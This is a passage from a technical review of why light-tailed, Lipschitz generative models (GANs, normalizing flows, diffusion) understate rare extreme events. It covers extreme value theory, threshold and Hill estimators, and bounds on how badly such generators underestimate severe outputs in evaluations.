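The proof bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant by the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In a network of ten layers, each with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and weights drawn independently with variance 1/512, this bound is about 22.6 per layer, or 3.5 × 10^13 for the whole network. Using the largest singular value of each matrix instead, which is only about 2, lowers the network's bound to about 1,000. If the layers are purely linear, the network's actual constant is only about 5, because the directions that one layer stretches most are rarely those that the next one stretches most.

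These differences determine whether the theorem is useful. When L is 5, the chance of exceeding the median by 10 is at most about 2.3%. When L is 1,000, the limit rises to 49.6%, barely below the 50% that holds for any distribution.

Diffusion can be worse because it has more steps to multiply. Suppose the data are standard normal and the sampler is perfect. With 1,000 equal steps and α = 0.99, each step multiplies the current value by 0.995 and adds noise with standard deviation 0.1. The finished sample is a weighted sum of all the noise, and the squared weights add up to 0.99, so the true L is just under 1.

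The step-by-step argument gives a very different constant, about 5 × 10^20. It treats each step as a function of the current value and all the noise, and passes the noise along unchanged. Each such step has a constant of √1.1, about 1.05, and the argument multiplies these constants over the whole chain. With the resulting constant, the theorem allows almost a 50% chance that a sample exceeds the median by 10, when the real chance is below 1 in 10^23.

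The generator in this example has a very light tail, but a tester can't learn anything about that tail from the product alone at any realistic threshold. A large product also doesn't show that the generator can produce extreme values. To get a numerical limit, a tester has to bound L for the whole function or measure the tail directly.

### Heavy-tailed noise

If a Lipschitz network keeps the tail of its noise, an obvious remedy is to give it heavier-tailed noise. The Pareto GAN of Huster and colleagues uses

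Z = (U^(−ξ) − 1)/ξ,

where U is uniform between 0 and 1. This noise has tail index ξ, and since a ReLU network is eventually linear, the output has the same index unless it is bounded. The authors estimate ξ from the training data before they fit the network.

They compared this with three alternatives on daily views of Wikipedia articles and on the times between keystrokes in a collection of 136 million keystrokes. They trained the networks on less than a tenth of each dataset and used the rest to test how well the networks extrapolated. The error in the table is the area between the real and generated tails on logarithmic scales, and lower is better.

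| Generator | Tail of the output | Error on keystrokes | Error on Wikipedia views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Bounded | 67.8 | 10.3 |
| Normal noise | Gaussian | 59.5 | 8.6 |
| Normal noise, exponentiated output | Log-normal | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| Pareto noise | Power law | 21.1 | 4.5 |

Pareto noise halved or nearly halved the error, even compared with the best alternative. The four generators differed much less on a standard test that mostly reflects the bulk of the distribution.

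Changing the noise alone was not enough. With a target in 1,000 dimensions, a GAN with Pareto noise and the usual loss had an average tail error of 197, compared with 132 for a GAN with normal noise. The error fell to 28 when Huster and colleagues also changed the loss. Their loss uses a root of each distance instead of the distance itself, which keeps the average finite if the root is high enough for the tail index.

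The tail-adaptive flow of Jaini and colleagues uses Student-t noise instead of Gaussian noise and learns the noise's degrees of freedom along with the rest of the model. In the Real-NVP test described above, this change raised the fitted tail coefficient from 0.15 to 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the data.

Liang and colleagues argue that a single ν gives the output equally heavy tails in every direction, which is wrong for data where one quantity is heavy-tailed and another is not. Their version uses a separate ν for each dimension. On insurance claims, the average log-likelihood rose from −1.88 with Gaussian noise to −1.66 with one shared ν and −1.60 with separate ones. On the daily returns of five industry indices, it rose from −5.02 to −4.70, and separate values added almost nothing. In both cases, most of the gain came from replacing Gaussian noise with heavy-tailed noise.

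Noise with too heavy a tail causes the opposite error. Liang and colleagues prove that a flow which is smooth and Lipschitz in both directions, with no points where its slope vanishes, preserves the exponent of a power law exactly, so it can't make a tail lighter if it started too heavy. A tester who chose Cauchy noise as a precaution would get far too many extreme events if the real tail were light.

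### Heavy tails added at the output

Heavy-tailed noise also gives the network extreme inputs, which networks handle badly. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (Hickling and Prangle, 2024) demonstrates this with a simple task. A network receives independent Student-t numbers and has to predict the last of them plus standard normal noise, so the best possible mean squared error is 1. With 100 inputs and ν = 30, which is nearly Gaussian, a ReLU network had a median error of 1.15. With ν = 1, the median error was 336 with ReLU activations and about 100,000 with sigmoid activations.

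Their solution is to keep Gaussian noise and an ordinary flow, and to create the heavy tail in a final transformation that is not Lipschitz. For a positive input z, leaving out adjustments of location and scale, it is

R(z) = (q(z)^(−λ) − 1)/λ,

where q(z) = 2(1 − Φ(z)) is the chance that a standard normal number is further from zero than z. It uses the same formula as the Pareto GAN, with q(z) in place of U, but applies it after the network instead of before. If z has a standard normal tail, the output has tail index λ. Negative inputs get a mirrored version with its own λ.

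Setting λ doesn't fully determine the generator's tail, because the network before this step also affects it. If the network stretches extreme values of z by a factor s, the output's index becomes λs², so a 10% stretch raises the index by 21%.

The output transformation has a large advantage over heavy-tailed noise only for extremely heavy tails. Hickling and Prangle tested both on synthetic data with 50 dimensions and measured the negative log-likelihood per dimension, where lower is better. For ν = 0.5, it was 3.68 with the output transformation and 5.22 with heavy-tailed noise whose ν they set to the correct value. For ν = 1, the figures were 2.54 and 2.62, and for ν = 2 or more they were equal. On the returns of 100 to 300 individual stocks, the output transformation did only slightly better.

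One of Hickling and Prangle's comparisons shows how hard it is to tell from likelihoods whether a model has the right tail. They prove that the output of COMET flows, an earlier method that also shapes the tail after the network, can't have a positive tail index. Yet with 10 dimensions and ν = 1, COMET had a likelihood score of 2.46, the same as the version of their own method that was given the correct tail index.

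A simpler approach is to compress the data before training and expand the samples afterwards. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) replaces each value x with log(1 + |x|), keeping the sign of x, trains an ordinary flow-matching model on the result, and applies the inverse to the model's samples. The logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which is far easier to learn. The method transforms only coordinates where a rough estimate of the power-law exponent is below 4. Between data and noise, the intermediate values resemble the original data raised to a power that falls from 1 to 0, so the tail gradually becomes lighter, which gives the method its name.

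Pachebat tested the method on synthetic data with 10 to 100 dimensions and power-law exponents from 1.5 to 2.5. The method had the lowest median Wasserstein error on the heavy-tailed coordinates in 13 of 16 settings. With 100 dimensions and an exponent of 1.5, its error was 0.53, compared with 0.92 for the better version of Hickling and Prangle's method and 3.32 for a flow with Student-t noise. In 10 dimensions, its estimate of the average of the worst 1% of outcomes had a median error of 23%, compared with 49% and 42% for those two methods, respectively.

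The method was also more stable, though less so than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports no severe divergences in 2,880 runs. However, the paper counts a Wasserstein error above 1 as a catastrophic failure, and by that cut-off the method failed in 14% of runs with 10 dimensions and an exponent of 1.5, compared with 8% for the flow with Student-t noise. At 100 dimensions, the method failed in 2% of runs and the Student-t flow in 59%.

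The method is still subject to the Lipschitz barrier in one respect, although Pachebat presents it as a way around it. The flow in logarithmic space is a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise, so its output is sub-Gaussian and can't reproduce the exponential tail of the compressed data. After the inverse transformation, the samples have at most a log-normal-type tail, whose index is zero. Huster and colleagues had already made the same point about GANs with exponentiated outputs.

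The compression still makes the error much smaller at realistic levels. In the earlier power-law example, severity exceeds s with probability 1/s, and the generator matches this up to severity 10,000. If the generator then continues in a straight line in logarithmic space, its one-in-a-million severity is 600,000, compared with 51,000 without the compression and a correct value of a million. Its one-in-a-billion severity is 83 million, compared with 100,000 without the compression and a correct value of a billion. The one-in-a-million error could be acceptable in an evaluation that extrapolates only a hundred times beyond its data, even though the theorem shows that neither generator has a power-law tail.

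### Heavy tails can make diffusion harder to train

Researchers have also built diffusion models with heavy-tailed noise. DLPM uses noise from the α-stable family of distributions, which includes the Gaussian and the Cauchy. All members of the family except the Gaussian have power-law tails. t-EDM uses Student-t noise. In *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026), Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello argue that heavy-tailed noise can make the model worse even when the data are heavy-tailed.

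Their theoretical argument divides the sampling error into two parts. The initialization error comes from starting the sampler from pure noise, when the real noising process leaves a trace of the data. The training error comes from training the network on a limited sample. In their bound for DLPM, the initialization error falls exponentially with the number of steps T, but the training error grows in proportion to T. In their bound for a Gaussian model, the initialization error falls only like 1/√T, but the training error doesn't grow with T.

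More steps therefore improve DLPM's initialization but make its learning errors accumulate. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two bounds rest on different smoothness assumptions, one is for continuous time and the other for discrete steps, and neither shows which model has the smaller actual error. Cherkaoui and colleagues also attribute DLPM's fast initialization to the way it shrinks the data at each step, not to its heavy tails.

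The experiments are stronger evidence. On synthetic heavy-tailed data with 150 dimensions and about 25,000 training samples, models with Gaussian noise recovered the tail about as well as the heavy-tailed models at the one-in-100 level and better at the one-in-10,000 level. DLPM did better on rainfall data from the eastern United States. Training clearly improved both heavy-tailed models on wildfire sizes, which are one-dimensional. The difficulty may therefore come from learning in many dimensions with few samples rather than from heavy-tailed noise itself.

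As a control, the heavy-tailed samplers were also run with the network's parameters set to zero, so that they used nothing learned from the data. On the synthetic data, the trained t-EDM had almost the same tail error as the version with zeroed parameters. Heavy-tailed noise produces extreme values by itself, so a generator can score well on a tail measure without having learned which extreme values are realistic. In a safety evaluation, such a generator might produce a plausible number of severe cases but get their content wrong.

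Cherkaoui and colleagues also tested the claim that heavy-tailed noise helps with rare categories. They trained small models on an image collection in which the largest class had ten times as many images as the smallest. The standard Gaussian model produced recognisable images of the rare classes at 56.3% of the rate in real data, compared with 11.3% for DLPM and 5.6% for t-EDM, the two heavy-tailed models. Each model was trained only once, and a rare image class differs from an extreme numerical value. Still, the results show that heavy-tailed noise is not a general remedy for missing rare outputs.

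These results are compatible with the light-tail theorem, because a Gaussian model can do well at the one-in-10,000 level and still fail further out. With little data, training errors can be larger than the error from the wrong tail. As the threshold moves beyond the data, the error from the wrong tail matters more, and a model with a positive tail index at least has a chance of being right.

That chance depends on the index. The Pareto GAN and the two-stage version of Hickling and Prangle's method estimate the index before training, while tail-adaptive flows fit it together with their other parameters. In every case, the value has to come from the few largest observations or from an assumption. A mistake in the index can have a large effect. If a generator matches the data at the one-in-10,000 level but has ξ = 0.5 where the true value is 1, its one-in-a-billion severity is too low by a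 factor of more than 300.

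## Extreme value theory and extrapolation beyond the data

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the tail index ξ from the largest observations in a sample and uses it to calculate how often even larger values should occur. It rests on two limit theorems, one for the largest value in a sample and one for all the values above a high threshold. Because both theorems describe limits, an extrapolation from a finite sample can follow the theory and still be wrong by orders of magnitude.

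### The limit theorem for maxima

Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent severities from the same distribution. For an unbounded distribution Mₙ keeps growing with n, so the theorem concerns the rescaled maximum (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ, where the constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ may depend on n. If the distribution of this quantity converges to anything other than a single fixed value, then after a shift and a change of scale the limit must be

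G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), for x with 1 + ξx > 0,

or exp(−e^(−x)) when ξ = 0. This is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett studied the possible limits in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko worked out in 1943 which distributions lead to each one.

| Type | ξ | Distributions with this limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | Positive | Power laws, such as the Cauchy (ξ = 1) and Student-t with ν degrees of freedom (ξ = 1/ν) |
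| Gumbel | Zero | Gaussian, exponential, log-normal |
| Weibull | Negative | Many bounded distributions, such as the uniform (ξ = −1) |

Each of the three types arises from a simple severity distribution. If P(S > s) = 1/s, the chance that Mₙ is at most nx is (1 − 1/(nx))^n, which tends to exp(−1/x), a Fréchet distribution. If P(S > s) = e^(−s), the chance that Mₙ is at most log n + x is (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which tends to the Gumbel form. If S is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that Mₙ is at most 1 − x/n tends to e^(−x), which is of Weibull type. The largest severity therefore grows in proportion to n in the first case, grows like log n in the second, and approaches its upper limit of 1 in the third.

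The theorem applies only if a limit exists. Mikosch and Yslas (2019), in *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks*, give the exact conditions for unbounded severities. The limit is Fréchet if and only if P(S > s) = s^(−α)·L(s), where L changes so slowly that L(cs)/L(s) tends to 1 for every positive c, and then ξ = 1/α. It is Gumbel if and only if there is a positive scale a(u), with a slope that tends to zero, such that

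P(S > u + a(u)·x) / P(S > u) → e^(−x)

as u grows. In other words, the tail above a high level looks exponential on a scale that changes slowly. The Weibull type requires a largest possible value, and the chance of landing within a small distance h of it must shrink roughly like a power of h.

A simpler test covers most textbook distributions. Let r(s) be P(S > s) divided by the probability density at s. If the slope of r converges to some value as s increases, the limit exists and ξ is that value. For an exponential distribution, r is constant, so ξ = 0. For a power law with P(S > s) = s^(−α), r is s/α, so ξ = 1/α. For a standard Gaussian, r is close to 1/s when s is large, and its slope tends to zero, so ξ = 0.

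For some distributions, the rescaled maximum has no limiting distribution. The tail P(S > s) = 1/log s is too heavy for any rescaling to produce one. Counts, such as the number of people harmed, can also lack a limit because they take only whole values. For a geometric distribution, the jumps between values never become small compared with the spread of the maximum. *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms* adds that when a count does have a limit, that limit can only be of Fréchet or Gumbel type.

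### Heavy-tailed, but of Gumbel type

The log-normal distribution often causes confusion because it is heavy-tailed, yet its maxima have the same Gumbel limit as those of a Gaussian. It is heavy-tailed because its tail falls only about as fast as exp(−(log s)²/2) or, in the equivalent definition that Pachebat uses, because the average of exp(λS) is infinite for every positive λ.

The definition of a heavy tail concerns the tail itself, while the theorem concerns the tail's shape after rescaling. Above a high level u, the natural scale of the excesses is about 1/u for a Gaussian and u/log u for a log-normal. The log-normal's scale keeps growing with u, so the distribution is heavy-tailed, but the slope of that scale falls to zero like 1/log u, so the maxima are Gumbel. For a power law, the scale is proportional to u, so its slope is constant.

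The Gumbel class therefore includes very different risks. Between the one-in-a-million and one-in-a-billion levels, severity rises from 4.75 to 6.00 for a standard Gaussian and from 116 to 403 for a standard log-normal. For the power law 1/s, it rises from a million to a billion. An estimate of ξ close to zero is evidence against a strong power law, but not evidence that the tail is light.

The name "Weibull" is also confusing. Weibull-type maxima come from bounded severities, but the Weibull distribution that engineers use for component lifetimes is unbounded and, as Pachebat points out, belongs to the Gumbel class.

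### From maxima to exceedances

The second theorem follows from the first with little extra work. The chance that all n severities are at most z is (1 − P(S > z))^n, which for large n and rare exceedances is close to exp(−n·P(S > z)). Comparing this with G shows that n·P(S > bₙ + aₙx) must be close to (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ). Dividing the value at a higher level by the value at a lower level u removes n and gives

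P(S > u + y, given S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where the scale σ depends on u. The right-hand side is the tail of the generalised Pareto distribution, and it becomes e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from 1974 and 1975, is that this approximation becomes exact as u approaches the top of the distribution. It holds under the same condition as the theorem for maxima and with the same ξ, as *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* (2026) sets out.

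If ξ is negative, the fitted distribution ends at u + σ/|ξ| and gives zero probability to any higher severity. Raising the threshold from u to v leaves a generalised Pareto distribution with the same ξ and a new scale, σ + ξ(v − u). This property, called threshold stability, justifies extrapolation because if the distribution fits above u, it also fits above every higher level, including levels that no observation has reached.

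Each theorem has its own method. The older method divides the data into equal blocks, such as years, and fits G to the largest value in each. Blocks that are too short can badly distort the forecast. *How long should a block be?* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) analyzes 921 daily maximum wind gusts from a station in southern California, none above 92 miles per hour. With one-day blocks, the forecast for the largest gust in 50 years was far above 92, while blocks longer than two days gave much lower and broadly consistent forecasts. Testers who have every score usually do better to keep all the high ones, because the older method uses only one score from a block with three severe outputs.

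### The threshold method

Suppose testers have scored 10,000 outputs on an open-ended scale. They first choose a threshold u, for example the level that the top 500 scores exceed, so that P(S > u) is about 0.05. They then subtract u from those 500 scores and fit σ and ξ to the results, usually by maximum likelihood, which selects the values that make the observed excesses most probable. The probability of a much higher severity t is then

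P(S > t) = P(S > u)·(1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The first factor is an ordinary count, and all of the extrapolation is in the second.

The next step is to check the fit with a quantile–quantile plot, which sets each observed excess against the value that the fitted distribution predicts for its rank. The points should lie near a straight line. Passing such a check does not show that ξ is accurate. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) reports fits to language model scores that passed a formal test although the apparent differences in ξ were mostly noise.

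Finally, the testers repeat the fit with other thresholds. By threshold stability, ξ and σ − ξu should stay constant, apart from noise, once u is high enough. But estimates from neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so a smooth plot is weaker evidence than it looks.

Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, applied the method to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua from 1878 to 2016. Fourteen procedures for choosing the threshold u gave values from 13.6 to 53.1 mm, and the resulting estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. The estimates of the 100-year rainfall still ranged only from 108 to 125 mm. This agreement is encouraging, but estimating the 100-year level from 139 summers of data requires hardly any extrapolation.

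### The Hill estimator

Researchers who are confident that the tail is a power law often use a simpler estimate of ξ, which Bruce Hill introduced in 1975. It is the average of log(S/u) over the k largest severities, where u is the next largest. If the tail above u is exactly a power law, log(S/u) has an exponential distribution with mean ξ, so the average estimates ξ. Its standard error is about ξ/√k, which is 0.022 for ξ = 0.5 and k = 500, compared with 0.067 for maximum likelihood.

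This precision depends on the power-law assumption, because the Hill estimator gives a positive estimate for any data. For a large Gaussian sample with the top 5% as exceedances, the estimate is about 0.21. Its standard error with k = 500 would be only 0.009, which makes a false power law look well established. Extrapolating from that estimate gives a one-in-a-billion severity of about 70, but the correct value is 6.0. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate, even though the tail keeps the same shape. For example, adding 10 to each Gaussian score lowers it from 0.21 to 0.035.

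On the Padua data, 21 procedures, nearly all based on Hill's estimator, put the 100-year rainfall anywhere from 48 to 348 mm.

### How uncertain the extrapolation is

Richard Smith showed in the 1980s that, for a large number k of exceedances and ξ above −1/2, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is approximately normal around the true value with standard error

(1 + ξ)/√k.

This applies if the exceedances are independent and follow a generalised Pareto distribution. With k = 500 and ξ = 0, the standard error is 0.045, so the 95% range is about −0.09 to 0.09. That looks precise, but suppose that P(S > u) = 0.05, σ = 1, and the testers want the probability of a severity 10 units above the threshold.

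| ξ | Probability of exceeding u + 10 | Expected number in a billion outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.09 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0004 |
| −0.045 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 85 |
| 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,300 |
| 0.045 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13,000 |
| 0.09 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 40,000 |

The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 100 million. A billion outputs would almost certainly contain no such event at the low end, but tens of thousands at the high end. If ξ were −0.1, the fitted distribution would end exactly at u + 10 and the estimate would be zero. The range is very lopsided, so a symmetrical error bar around 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ would be misleading.

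Holding σ at 1 exaggerates the spread somewhat, because both parameters are estimated from the same data and the fitted σ tends to be too low when the fitted ξ is too high. If σ changes by the average amount the theory predicts, the range becomes roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and its ends still differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

The method is fairly reliable just beyond the data, but its reliability falls very quickly further out. With σ fixed at 1 and the same range of ξ, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 at 2 units above the threshold and by a factor of 12 at 5 units.

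More data helps slowly, because the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Reducing the range of ξ to ±0.01 takes about 38,000 exceedances, or 770,000 outputs at the same 5% rate. The estimates at 10 units would then differ by a factor of 2.7 between the ends of that range. An event with probability 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ would appear only about twice in that many outputs, so extrapolation would do better than counting, provided that the generalised Pareto distribution is right all the way to u + 10.

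The formula also assumes independence, but outputs from the same prompt are not independent. For a stationary sequence with weak long-range dependence, the maximum of m values behaves like the maximum of θm independent ones, where θ is between 0 and 1. In simulations by Belzile and Davison, ignoring dependence between successive values made estimates of high severities much too large.

### Bias, variance and the threshold

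A low threshold leaves many exceedances and a small standard error, but it biases the estimate of ξ by including ordinary outputs whose distribution may have little to do with the tail. A high threshold reduces the bias but leaves few exceedances, so the estimate is noisy. The standard error reflects the noise but not the bias.

The estimate converges on the true ξ only if the number of exceedances grows with the sample while their share of it shrinks towards zero. Always using the top 5% breaks this rule. Under a common assumption about how quickly the tail approaches a power law, the best number of exceedances for Hill's estimator grows like n^(2/3). Ten times as many outputs then provide only 4.6 times as many useful exceedances, and the error falls by a factor of 2.2 instead of the usual 3.2. The exact optimum depends on other features of the tail that are even harder to estimate than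 ξ.

Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold u and found none entirely satisfactory. In one set of simulations, they drew samples of 2,000 from 16 distributions and estimated the one-in-1,000 level. Depending on the procedure and the distribution, the typical error was 1.3 to 5.4 times that of an oracle that chose the threshold knowing the true answer. Many automatic procedures returned the lowest threshold available. They also question whether a correct threshold exists, since most distributions change gradually from their centre to their tail.

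### Slow convergence

Even very large samples can give an estimate of ξ far from its limiting value. Belzile and Davison fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to ten million Gaussian values above each of three thresholds. The limiting value is zero, but the estimates were −0.123 for the top 10% of the distribution, −0.117 for the top 5% and −0.088 for the top 1%. Sampling noise is negligible with ten million exceedances, so the departures from zero come from using a finite threshold.

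Gaussian maxima are known for this. Peter Hall proved in 1979 that no choice of aₙ and bₙ makes the gap between their distribution and the Gumbel limit shrink faster than 1/log n. For the most common constants, Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, show that the largest gap is approximately

(log log n)² / (16e·log n).

This expression falls only from 0.0115 for a million draws to 0.0092 for a trillion. A gap of 0.01 in the distribution of the maximum is small, but the same slow convergence affects estimates far out in the tail, where small absolute errors are large relative to the probabilities being estimated.

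Using a different ξ at each level improves the approximation. Statisticians call this a penultimate approximation because it describes the tail shortly before the limit. For Gaussian maxima, the corrected ξ is about −1/(2·log n), which is still −0.024 when n is a billion. According to *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019), this correction reduces the error from order 1/log n to order 1/(log n)².

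For modest extrapolation, a fitted ξ can work better than the limiting value. For a log-normal distribution, whose limit is also zero, the fitted ξ was 0.28 for the top 20% of the data and 0.22 for the top 1%. Fitting to the top 5% gave a ξ of 0.25, which reproduced the one-in-1,000 severity almost exactly. Setting ξ to the theoretically correct value of zero gave only 68% of that severity.

The same values give wrong estimates further out. Extending the log-normal fit from the top 5% gives a one-in-a-billion severity of about 850, roughly double the true 403, and overstates the probability of reaching 850 about a hundredfold. The Gaussian fit from the top 5% underestimates the extremes. Its negative ξ implies a maximum severity of roughly 5.6, but a billion Gaussian draws would contain several larger values. Testers would find little wrong with either fit at the levels that 10,000 outputs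 can reach. They also couldn't tell from ξ = 0.25 alone whether the severities followed a log-normal or a true power law with exponent 4.

### No guarantee for a finite sample

Both theorems describe a limit but don't give the threshold at which the approximation becomes good, and that threshold can lie beyond any realistic sample. Suppose severity is standard normal for all but one output in a million, and follows the power law P(S > s) = 1/s for the remaining one. The theorems apply with ξ = 1, but the power law makes up most of the tail only above a severity of about 5. A sample of 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of containing no outputs from the power law, in which case the threshold method typically estimates a negative ξ and a maximum severity of around 6. A billion outputs would include about ten with severity above 100.

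Better statistical methods cannot completely remove this problem. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no single estimator can learn the probability of exceeding the sample maximum to any desired relative accuracy for all continuous distributions. They start with the discrete version, the probability of outcomes that the sample does not contain. They construct pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples even though the probabilities of their unseen outcomes differ by a factor of 7/5, so an estimator that uses only the sample must give the same answer for both.

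The guaranteed failure is modest. In the discrete case, the explicit constants give an error of more than 0.01% with a probability of more than 0.01%. The result therefore rules out a universal method, but it does not rule out useful extrapolation. Learning becomes possible with an assumption about the tail, such as a power law.

Gupta and Deo (2026), in *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, use a strong assumption to learn the tail at an intermediate level and extrapolate to events too rare to appear in the data. From 10,000 observations, for example, the method might use the 100 largest to estimate the probability of a one-in-100-million event. If the tail settles into a stable power law, the relative error of the estimated probability tends to zero as the events become rarer. For light tails such as the Gaussian, their guarantee covers only the logarithm of the probability.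 If the true probability is 10⁻⁸, a 10% error in its logarithm allows estimates from 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 6.3 × 10⁻⁸. They warn that the method can fail if different mechanisms dominate at different levels, as in the mixture above.

A much weaker assumption makes the estimate safer but nearly useless far beyond the data. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (2015) assumes only that the probability density in the tail is convex, meaning that it falls less and less steeply, and looks for the worst tail consistent with the rest of the distribution. Suppose that 5% of outputs exceed u and that the density and its slope at u match those of an exponential tail. A convex density could place almost half of those outputs beyond any level, however high. The worst-case probability of exceeding u + 10 is therefore 2.5%, about 10,000 times the exponential estimate of 2.3 in a million.

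## How far a light-tailed generator can understate a rare event

Gaussian concentration limits how often a Lipschitz generator can produce a severity above t. If we also know, or are willing to assume, how often real outputs exceed t, the ratio of the two shows how badly the generator must understate the risk. For a generator with Lipschitz constant L and median severity M, and a real exceedance probability p(t),

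understatement ≥ p(t) / (1 − Φ((t − M)/L)).

This is a minimum, because the generator's true rate may be far below the limit. If the ratio is below 1, the theorem does not prove a shortfall, but there may still be one.

### Gaussian against Student t

Take the simplest possible generator, whose severity is a single standard normal number. It has L = 1 and M = 0, and its tail equals the limit exactly. Suppose that real severities follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (ξ = 1/3), rescaled to have variance 1. The real tail then has a closed form,

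p(x) = (arctan(1/x) − x/(1 + x²))/π,

which is close to 0.21/x³ when x is large.

| Severity above | Real outputs | Generator | Real rate divided by generator's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.0069 | 0.0013 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.000032 | 97 |
| 6 | 0.00095 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 960,000 |
| 10 | 0.00021 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The two distributions have the same mean and variance, and the generator slightly overstates how often moderately severe outputs occur. In 10,000 outputs from each, about 228 from the generator and 203 from the heavier-tailed distribution would be more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a billion outputs from each, about one from the generator and 950,000 from the heavier-tailed distribution would be more than 6 standard deviations above the mean.

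About ten of 10,000 real severities would be above 6, so anyone with that much data would notice the problem. The error is dangerous when evaluators have only the generator's samples, or when the largest severity in their real data is well below the threshold that matters.

For a steeper generator, the guaranteed shortfall begins at a higher severity. Compared with the same Student t, it begins at 2.1 when L = 1, 6.3 when L = 2, 20 when L = 5 and 46 when L = 10. About one real output in 460,000 exceeds 46, so with L = 10 the theorem guarantees no shortfall for events more common than that.

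The real tail is usually estimated, so the ratio is uncertain too. In the threshold example of the previous section, 5% of real outputs exceeded u, and the probability of exceeding u + 10 was between 4 × 10⁻¹³ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, with a central estimate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose that a generator with L = 2 also has 5% of its outputs above u. Its probability of exceeding u + 10 is at most 1 − Φ(1.645 + 5), or 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The generator then understates the central estimate by a factor of at least 150,000 and the highest by at least 2.6 million. If the lowest estimate is right, the theorem doesn't guarantee any understatement.

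### The slope a generator needs

Turning the bound around gives the smallest Lipschitz constant that could produce the right rate. If the generator is to exceed t with probability p, then 1 − Φ((t − M)/L) must be at least p, which means that

L ≥ (t − M)/Φ⁻¹(1 − p).

The table gives this minimum for four real tails, when the generator has the correct median.

| Real tail | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a billion |
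|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(−x) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Standard log-normal | 6.8 | 24 | 67 |
| Power law, x⁻² | 9.8 | 210 | 5,300 |
| Power law, 1/x | 320 | 210,000 | 170 million |

Under the inverse-square law, each thousandfold drop in probability multiplies the severity by about 32. As p falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, Φ⁻¹(1 − p) rises only from 3.1 to 4.8 to 6.0, so the slope must increase to make up the difference.

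These figures are too low for a generator that has to be right at more than one threshold. A straight line with slope 210 exceeds 1,000 once in a million draws, as the inverse-square law requires, but it also exceeds 100 about a third of the time, when the correct rate is 1 in 10,000. To match the law at every threshold, the generator needs a small slope for ordinary noise and a very large one for extreme noise. Jaini and colleagues give the slope of the increasing function that does this as the density of the noise divided by the density of the target at each point. For the inverse-square law, the slope reaches 53 at the one-in-1,000 level, 2,500 at one in a million and 97,000 at one in a billion.

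More inputs don't help. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that no Lipschitz function of any number of Gaussian inputs can produce a given distribution on the real line with a smaller L than this increasing function of one input. (They assume that the distribution has a density and covers the whole line.)

A network could simply have a very large L, or none at all. Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, therefore drop the assumption of a finite Lipschitz constant and ask how steep the function must be on average. Their starting point is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality,

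variance of f(Z) ≤ average of ‖∇f(Z)‖²,

where ∇f is the gradient of f. The inverse-square law has infinite variance, so the mean squared slope has to be infinite too. For the rescaled Student t the inequality requires a mean squared slope of only 1, the same as for a standard Gaussian. The difference appears at the fourth power. A Student t with 3 degrees of freedom has no finite fourth moment, and a version of the inequality for higher moments then makes the average fourth power of the slope infinite.

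A weaker form of the variance bound still applies when the fit is approximate. If the order-2 Wasserstein distance between the generated and real distributions is at most ε, the root-mean-square slope must be at least the real standard deviation minus ε. For example, if the real standard deviation is 100 and ε is 10, the slope must be at least 90.

Networks can be this steep. In a model that moves noise along a learned velocity field for one unit of time, Tam and colleagues note that the logarithm of the overall slope is at most the accumulated slope of the field. An overall slope of 97,000 therefore needs an accumulated slope of only 11.5. When the target density is known up to a constant, they also propose working in transformed coordinates such as arsinh(x), which grows like a logarithm. In logarithmic coordinates the inverse-square law needs a slope of 3.1 at the one-in-a-billion level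 instead of 97,000.

They warn that steep functions magnify rounding errors. In this one-dimensional example the effect is small. Single precision stores a number near 6 to within 0.00000024, and a slope of 97,000 turns that into an error of about 0.02 in a severity of 31,600. Learning the function seems the more serious obstacle. The slope has to reach 2,500 only for noise that occurs once in a million draws, and a training set with fewer than a million examples will rarely include the correct output for such noise. This fits the results described earlier, in which trained generators missed extremes that a Lipschitz function could have reproduced.

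### A rare cluster behind a gap

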